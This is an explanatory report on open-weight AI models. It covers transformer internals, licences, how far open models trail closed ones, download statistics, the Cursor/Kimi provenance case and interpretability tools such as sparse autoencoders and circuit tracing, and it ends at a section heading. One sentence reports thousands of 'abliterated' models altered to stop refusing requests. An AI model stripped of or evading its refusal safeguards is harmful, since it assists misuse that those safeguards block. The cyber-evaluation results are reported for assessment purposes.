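# Open-weight AI models and the public tools for inspecting and altering their internals

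## What an outsider can do with a model's weights

A large language model is a program that calculates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a piece of text. Most companies that build one keep it on their own servers and let customers use it through a website or a paid connection. Some developers publish the model's weights as files that anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learned in training and that determine how it turns input into output. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models.

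Anyone who has the files can run the model without asking the developer, inspect every number it computes on the way to an answer, and alter the model. The developer cannot take the files back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that no one can recall copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

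### One sentence through a transformer

Suppose someone gives a model the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the sentence roughly as follows.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of weights then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer of the model in turn adds to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

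Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at the computation. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for the token "is", it computes a score for every token up to that point and copies over a blend of information, weighted towards the tokens with high scores. This is how something about "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence. The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Both parts read the residual stream, do their calculation and add the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole layer in one line:

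$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the layer adds. After the last layer, a table of weights converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. If the model has learned the relevant geography, "Austin" gets the highest probability.

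The weights are the same for every sentence, but the vectors, called activations, exist only while the model processes this one. Replacing "Dallas" with "Seattle" changes the activations from that token onwards but none of the weights.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it, and an analyst can read it partway through the model. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step early. This assumes that the remaining layers contribute nothing, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains. *MicroLens* (2026) applied the logit lens and a second readout, the J-lens, to a 34-layer model, using prompts that lead from a city to its state to the state's capital. At the token "Dallas", the J-lens had "Texas" among its top five words from about layer 7, while the logit lens showed it only from layer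 22. The layer at which a concept seems to appear therefore depends a good deal on the readout. At the end of the sentence, the J-lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of cases, typically at layers 23 and 27 respectively.

In the same experiment, when "California" replaced "Texas" in the activations at "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still named Dallas and the weights were unchanged. The two-step pattern did not hold everywhere. On 51 prompts that ran from a world city to its country and then its capital, the capital showed up no later than the country in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city.

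A user of a chat window would have seen one word, "Austin", in either case.

### Concepts as directions

To swap Texas for California, one has to know where "Texas" is in a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers. There is no reason to expect it at any single position because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole vector space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Most tools for analysing models rest instead on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the entries that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

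The idea goes back to an observation about word vectors. Take the vector for "king", add a certain "male to female" vector, and the result lies close to "queen":

$$\text{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{king}) + v_{\text{male} \to \text{female}}$$

Even this famous result was less consistent than it sounds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one.

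There are still decent reasons to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Much of a neural network's arithmetic is linear, and the network can process information in that form with little distortion. A model also has to represent far more concepts than its vectors have entries. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual explanation of how it does so, the superposition hypothesis, which says that the model packs concepts into overlapping directions. Researchers try to undo the overlap with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split an activation into directions from a large dictionary. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, often by adding a direction to the residual stream.

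The assumption that models represent concepts as directions is a poor one in its strong form, that every concept is a direction. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and numbers on a spiral in models doing addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for language models, but accepts that directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form, that some concepts are directions, can't be refuted, because any failure can be blamed on the choice of concept. They want every such claim to specify the model, the location inside it, the concept and the test inputs. They also list more than thirty papers that invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify their methods.

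What researchers find in a model's activations can depend on the labels they use. In one example, they used a linear readout to recover the state of the board from the activations of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. The readout was right 62–75% of the time when it labeled pieces "black" and "white", but 99% of the time when it labeled them "my" and "your" pieces. The activations already contained the information, but the researchers had not thought to look for it in those terms.

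Even a good readout doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In the Dallas example, finding "Texas" in the activations shows only that the information is available to later layers. The swap that produced "Sacramento" is evidence that those layers depend on it, and making that swap requires access to the activations.

### Levels of access

Several arrangements fall between a chat window and a full release. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. A fine-tuning API also lets the customer train the model on extra examples, on the provider's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges these options on a spectrum of seven steps, beginning with models such as Google's Flamingo that outsiders cannot use at all. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable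 Scientific Inference?*, ask which scientific conclusions closed and open-weight models can support. The table draws on both sources, but omits the report's fully closed step and merges its two most open steps, which differ only in whether the licence restricts use.

| Access | What an outsider can read | What an outsider can change | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface (ChatGPT in a browser) | The finished output | The prompt, and whatever settings the product offers | Weights, activations, training data; usually also filters, the provider's standing instructions and the exact version |
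| API (Claude 4) | The output; from some providers, the probabilities of the tokens in it | The prompt and some generation settings | Weights, activations, training data, the full range of probabilities, and most of the software around the model |
| Fine-tuning API (GPT-5) | The same as through an API, now for the customised model | The model's behaviour, through further training on the customer's examples | The weights before and after that training, activations, the provider's own training data |
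| Downloadable weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | All weights, all activations, the probability of every possible next token | The weights and the activations | Training data, and as a rule the training code and intermediate versions |
| Full release (OLMo, Pythia) | All of the above plus training data, training code and intermediate versions | The training process too, for anyone with the computers to rerun it | Little about the model; how other companies deploy it |

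The biggest difference is between the third and fourth rows. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider gives users access to its internal states, and they rule out closed models for research into mechanisms. They also identify three difficulties with using closed models for research on behaviour, and downloadable weights largely remove each of them.

A downloaded model stays the same, while closed models change and can be withdrawn. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance on a test of whether a number is prime shifted by up to 60%. Those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available for anyone to check.

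A chat product can include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components, and an outsider cannot reliably tell which of them produced a given answer. Running the weights alone removes this uncertainty, but the result then applies to the model and may not hold for a product that contains it.

The last difficulty is that text output gives limited evidence of what a model has learned. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. One way to test the model's grasp of the physical world is to compare the probability it assigns to "leaves", which would be odd but would work, with the probability it assigns to "water", which would not. The model's top prediction may be some other word, in which case the output won't show which of the two is more probable. Anyone with the weights can compute both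 probabilities.

Closed models are still useful for research. Researchers can use them to show that a task is possible, and anyone who studies how AI products affect the public has to study the products the public uses.

### What the weights do not contain

For research into mechanisms, Michaelov and colleagues rate open weights as sufficient only "sometimes". The most common reason is that the training data is missing. Training adjusts the weights many times in response to a very large amount of text, and the final weights reflect only the sum of those adjustments. The files don't list the documents used, and no method can recover such a list from the weights. If a model recites a long passage word for word, the passage was probably in its training data, but failure to recite it is very weak evidence that it wasn't.

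Having only the weights is most limiting when interpreting test results. A model may do well on a test because it can solve the problems or because it saw them in training, and an outsider can't tell which from the weights. Finding out requires searching the training data. Other questions require checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or several training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

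Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) gives examples of research that becomes possible with the training data. Ai2 is the American research institute that builds the OLMo models and publishes them in full. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Another group compared models' stated knowledge cutoffs with the information the models actually rely on. Ai2 has an interest in saying that full release was essential to this work, but the claim seems right for the test-question study, which examined the contents of the training data.

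The same gap affects the study of directions. One study in the survey by Lee and colleagues found that a model tends to represent a relation linearly when the related pairs often occur together in its training text. This is true of countries and their capitals, but mostly not of companies and their chief executives. Someone with only the weights could discover that the model represents the first relation linearly and not the second, but could not check whether the training text explains the difference.

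### Open-weight and open-source

Most open-weight models do not meet the Open Source AI Definition, although companies often call them "open source". The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to individual parts of a system, so even "open source weights" must come with the code and information about the data used to produce them.

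Llama falls short because its licence restricts use and Meta has not published the training code. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience project, comes with its data and code, but its licence also limits what people may do with it, which is hard to reconcile with use "for any purpose". Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, list Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as systems that do not comply.

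The definition is somewhat unclear about how much data it requires. Its text asks for a full description of the training data and a list of where to get any that is available. A separate explanation, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, includes all legally shareable training data among the required components. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reserving the term "fully open source AI" for systems that release their complete training data and placing those that only meet the definition one level lower.

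Whether a model is labelled "open source" or "open weight" matters less for inspecting its internals than the debate over the label might suggest. An outsider can read Llama's activations as easily as OLMo's. The licence determines what they may lawfully do with the model, and access to the training data determines how many of their findings they can trace to a cause.

Using a model also takes more than permission to download it. Michaelov and colleagues concede that running an open-weight model can take substantial computing resources and expertise, and analysing one takes more. It is therefore an open question who can use this access in practice. It is also unsettled who is responsible for the results when an outsider publishes a finding about a model, or changes it and passes it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that it is unclear who should be held accountable for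 harmful modifications.

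## Which open-weight models exist and what is built on them

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, publishes Qwen, the most downloaded family of open-weight models. Its Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Meta keep some of their models closed and publish the weights of others. Europe's main developer is Mistral, a French company.

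Each developer sets its own licence terms. In *Open Language Models*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) separates permissive licences from custom ones that add conditions. The table follows his account, except that Mistral's entry comes from the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Developer | Open-weight models | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 (permissive) |
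| DeepSeek | R1, V3.2, V4-Pro | MIT (permissive) |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | MIT for GLM-5.2; GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 | Custom licence for Kimi K3, with conditions for large hosts and large products |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | MIT |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0; Gemma 1 to 3 had use restrictions |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0 |
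| Meta | Llama 4, Muse Spark Open | Custom licences with branding rules and use restrictions; a revenue threshold for companies that host Muse |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B | Unrestricted use |

A permissive licence lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the weights as long as they keep the copyright notice. The custom licences are less predictable. Lambert notes that much of their content has never come before a court, and that developers have largely not followed rules such as putting "Llama" in the name of every derivative model.

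Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million, from any source, over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A separate clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use, such as downloading the model to study its activations.

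Companies that publish weights don't publish them for every model. Epoch AI's database lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

### Full releases

Few developers publish the training data and code as well. Besides Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, Lambert lists Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much of the training data, but not all. Lambert helped build OLMo and campaigns for more investment in open models, so he is not a neutral source, but the contents of each release are easy to check.

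Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The report lists ten criteria beside that result, but they come from the Initiative's older definition for software and don't cover training data, so it is unclear which standard Mozilla applied. The report also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with data and training code.

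### The largest models

The model card for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. The model uses only 104 billion of them for each token because it has a mixture-of-experts design. In all but one of its 93 layers, the feed-forward part consists of 896 smaller networks, called experts, and the layer selects 16 of them for each token. Moonshot trained the model to work with weights stored in a 4-bit format, but the download is still 1.56 terabytes.

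Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described a Beijing-based company's model as the largest open model by parameter count at launch. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion and uses 17 billion, hence the "397B-A17B" in its name. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), Alibaba previewed a Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters in July 2026, though a preview does not mean the weights were released.

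### How far open models trail closed ones

Moonshot AI says on its launch page that Kimi K3 is weaker overall than two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Several groups have tried to estimate how many months open models are behind closed ones. Their work includes Mozilla's fit; the results in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings; *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI); and a tracker by yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

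| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | The best available on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
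| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models tested | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from how the lag is measured. In its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last day on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day. To test for significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treated it as having caught up.

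This rule is lenient, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months. Epoch also counts from the last day the matched model still led, which gives a shorter lag than counting from one release date to the other, as AISI and yaroslavvb do. Over the same period, the average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

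The measured lag also depends on the task. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, which cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. AISI also ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of about seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model that stalls may lack either the cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The first lag is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and the second is at the short end of that range.

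A short lag can hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved sharply. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an early test of this by AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20.

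Mozilla measured something else again: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It fitted trends to data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on such tasks. In the fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months and open models trail by 4.4 months. The two figures together give the ratio between the tasks each can handle at a given moment:

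$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

Claude Opus 4.6 has a task length of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model at that ratio would have a task length of about 7 hours. In Mozilla's fit, task length also doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but that forecast is weakly supported because it relies on two fitted lines from what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction.

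Estimates based on public benchmarks probably understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts for open models, and a host may run a model badly.

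### Who downloads and builds on what

The best counts of use come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026, assigning each to a region by the headquarters of the organisation that released it. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European models. A year earlier, the American total had been nearly twice the Chinese one. The three regional totals for March 2026 add up to 2.04 billion, but the report elsewhere gives over 3 billion for the same set of models.

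Qwen accounts for 942 million of the downloads and Llama for 476 million. Qwen's lead is larger among derivatives, which are models that others make by further training or adapting an existing one. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama, whose share had peaked at 44% in August 2024.

A download in these figures is any request for a model's files. A software test that fetches a small model every night therefore adds to the count each time, while a cloud company that saves one copy and serves it to thousands of customers may add to it only once. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Among models with more than 250 billion, DeepSeek has the largest share of downloads, at 47%.

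Models rank differently by actual use than by downloads. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to whichever company runs the model they want, records how much text each model processes. Among the ten most used open models there each month, DeepSeek had 31% of the traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27%. Llama's share had dropped to zero by August 2025, despite ranking second in downloads. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models of any kind on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them.

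Neither source shows how many finished products contain an open-weight model. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production.

### From base model to product

Several other parties may handle a base model between the company that trains it and the person who uses a product built on it, and each can pass on less information about the model's origin than it received. The fullest record comes from the base model's developer, which posts the weights with a licence and a model card (a page describing the model), but usually not the training data.

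Other people build derivative models from released ones, and Hugging Face has a tag for naming the parent. Lambert and Brand rely on this tag for their counts, so they miss derivatives without it. Some derivatives also show their ancestry in their names. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. A count by the headquarters of the releasing company still classifies it as Chinese. Other derivatives come from people unaffiliated with a company. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads on its site to models by individuals or by groups without a clear home country. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 models listed under "abliterated", the term for models altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

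The next step is often compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model can run on a smaller machine. Volunteers upload compressed copies of popular models in formats such as GGUF and MLX. Lambert and Brand leave these copies out of their derivative counts because they would inflate the numbers. Rounding the weights also changes the activations slightly, so the original model's name no longer identifies exactly what is running.

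A host then runs a copy of the model on its servers and sells access. Customers request a model by name and receive text. They can't inspect the files, so they have to trust the host about which version they're getting and how compressed it is. For this reason, Epoch AI's database lists some models separately for each host. It has one entry for Kimi K2.5 and another for Kimi K2.5 as run by the company Fireworks.

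The company that builds the final product chooses what to call the model inside it. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model named Composer 2. The launch post credited "our first continued pretraining run" for the improvement and named no base model, according to cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*. The base model was Kimi K2.5, which Cursor confirmed after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model.

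Cursor had changed the model a great deal. Lee Robinson, its vice-president for developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for further training. Without that data, outsiders can't reconstruct what Cursor did to the base, even though they know which model it is.

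The missing name was not evidence of a licence breach. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Technical tests can sometimes identify a model's base, but here the origin came out because people happened to look. Nobody knows how many other products contain an unnamed open-weight model. Kimi K3's licence allows for more of them, because it waives the duty to display the model's name for anyone who uses the model through one of Moonshot's certified hosts, however large the product.

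## Reading a model with sparse dictionaries

The linear readout that recovered the Othello board is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. An analyst trains a probe on labelled examples, such as sentences that do and don't mention Texas, so it can only find concepts the analyst thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels, so researchers use them to look for the directions a model relies on without knowing in advance what those directions are.

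### How a sparse autoencoder works

The entries in an SAE's dictionary of directions are called latents, and the SAE rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. The encoder determines which latents to use and how strongly, and the decoder adds up their directions. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the version that Google DeepMind uses in its public tools:

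$$\mathbf{f} = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and multiplying it by $\mathbf{x}$ and adding the offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ gives each latent a score $z$. JumpReLU keeps a score if it is above that latent's threshold $\theta$ and otherwise replaces it with zero:

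$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The result, $\mathbf{f}$, lists the strength of every latent, and nearly all of its entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, then adds the products and a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

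Training adjusts the two matrices, the offsets and the thresholds to reduce this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, $\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$ is the number of active latents, known as L0, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent, which the analyst sets.

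Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.8, 2.4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder could rebuild the activation exactly in two ways:

$$1.8\,(1, 0) + 2.4\,(0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4) = 3\,(0.6, 0.8)$$

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the sparsity penalty is 0.2 for two latents and 0.1 for one, so training favours the single latent.

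The encoder must reach this answer in one step. If its rows are the same three directions and its offsets are zero, the scores are 1.8, 2.4 and 3. With a threshold of 2.5 for each latent, only the third stays active, and the reconstruction is exact. Early SAEs used a plain ReLU, which removes only negative scores. Here, a ReLU would keep all three latents and produce (3.6, 4.8), twice the activation. Lowering every offset by 2.5 would turn off the first two latents, but it would also cut the third from 3 to 0.5. A threshold avoids this problem because it turns off latents that score below it and leaves the other scores unchanged.

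Many earlier SAEs also penalized the total strength of the latents instead of the number active. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of strength, the best value for the third latent would be 2.8, which is too low. Penalizing the number removes this bias but makes training harder, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same and so provides no signal for adjusting the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by using the scores very close to a threshold to estimate the effect of moving it.

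The toy example also shows a weakness. The penalty would favour the single direction even if the activation (1.8, 2.4) came from two separate concepts that happened to occur together. SAEs learn such false combinations in toy models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether they also do so in real models.

### How latents get labels

Training a dictionary doesn't label its latents, and there can be a million of them, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded which latents were active across 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they took 40 short passages that activated it, marked the relevant words, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the passages had in common. They estimated the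 cost at $200 per million latents.

A label is a guess that can be tested by checking whether it predicts when the latent will be active in other text. The table shows three of their tests, the cost of each with Llama 70B as the scoring model, and the rank correlation between each test's scores and human ratings.

| Test | Task for the scoring model, given the label | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
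|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Pick out the passages in which the right words are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predict the latent's strength at every word | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities of the words in the prompt, which the providers of leading closed models don't supply.

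Typical labels are informative but far from exact. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Guessing would score 0.5 on a test where half the passages activate the latent.

The choice of example passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a latent most strongly, the labels were specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. Some latents are hard to describe by their input. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, so researchers have to label it by changing the latent and observing the output.

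*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from difficult negative examples, which resemble the concept but should not activate the latent. This matters on Neuronpedia, a free website for exploring latents, because an automatic label there can look as definite as a well-tested one.

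### From latents to circuits

Active latents suggest what information is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Connecting latents in different layers is difficult because of the feed-forward networks between them. A network's response to one latent depends on the rest of the activation, so a connection measured on one sentence may not hold on another.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by replacing the feed-forward network. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but learns to predict the network's output from its input. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to the score of latent $j$ in a later layer, on the same token, is then a simple product:

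$$\text{contribution}_{i \to j} = f_i \,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ on this token, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder row of latent $j$. If $f_i$ is 3 and the dot product of $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is 0.5, latent $i$ adds 1.5 to the score of latent $j$. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it describes the connection for every input, and only $f_i$ changes.

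The same kind of calculation shows which tokens directly activate an early latent. For one latent in the small version of GPT-2, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames. Transcoders made latents easier to connect without making them harder to understand. In a blind comparison on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

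*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent takes input from one layer and helps predict the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as one latent instead of ten.

The free library *circuit-tracer* lets outsiders apply the method to open-weight models. It runs a prompt and records the active latents, then computes the direct effect of each latent and input token on every other latent and on the possible next tokens. These effects are the links in an attribution graph, whose nodes are the latents and tokens. Removing the least important nodes makes the graph small enough to read. The graph also has error nodes, which stand for the part of the computation that the transcoders miss. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how adding these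 errors back at each layer preserves the original model's outputs.

For the prompt about the state containing Dallas, a graph could show a latent for Dallas activating one for Texas, which raises the score of "Austin". Standard graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents an extension by the OpenMOSS project that adds latents for attention. Anyone can use it on Neuronpedia to produce graphs for the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B.

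A graph is a hypothesis about the model, and the usual test is to change a latent and see whether the output changes as predicted. A careful edit leaves the SAE's or transcoder's error in place. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $D$ the matrix of decoder directions, and $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ the latents before and after the edit, the new activation is:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + D(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

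Putting in the edited reconstruction instead would also remove the reconstruction error, so the analyst could not tell which change altered the output. Even an edit that leaves the error in place can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

Because each CLT latent can contribute directly to layers far ahead, a CLT can also misrepresent the steps a model took. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post about one week of research, found that in a toy model a CLT can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still predict the right output. In the Dallas example, such a graph could link "Dallas" straight to "Austin" even if the model had worked out "Texas" first. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, because skipping the intermediate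 step may take fewer latents. The evidence from real models is preliminary, but it is a good reason to compare a CLT's graph with one from ordinary transcoders.

### Gemma Scope 2

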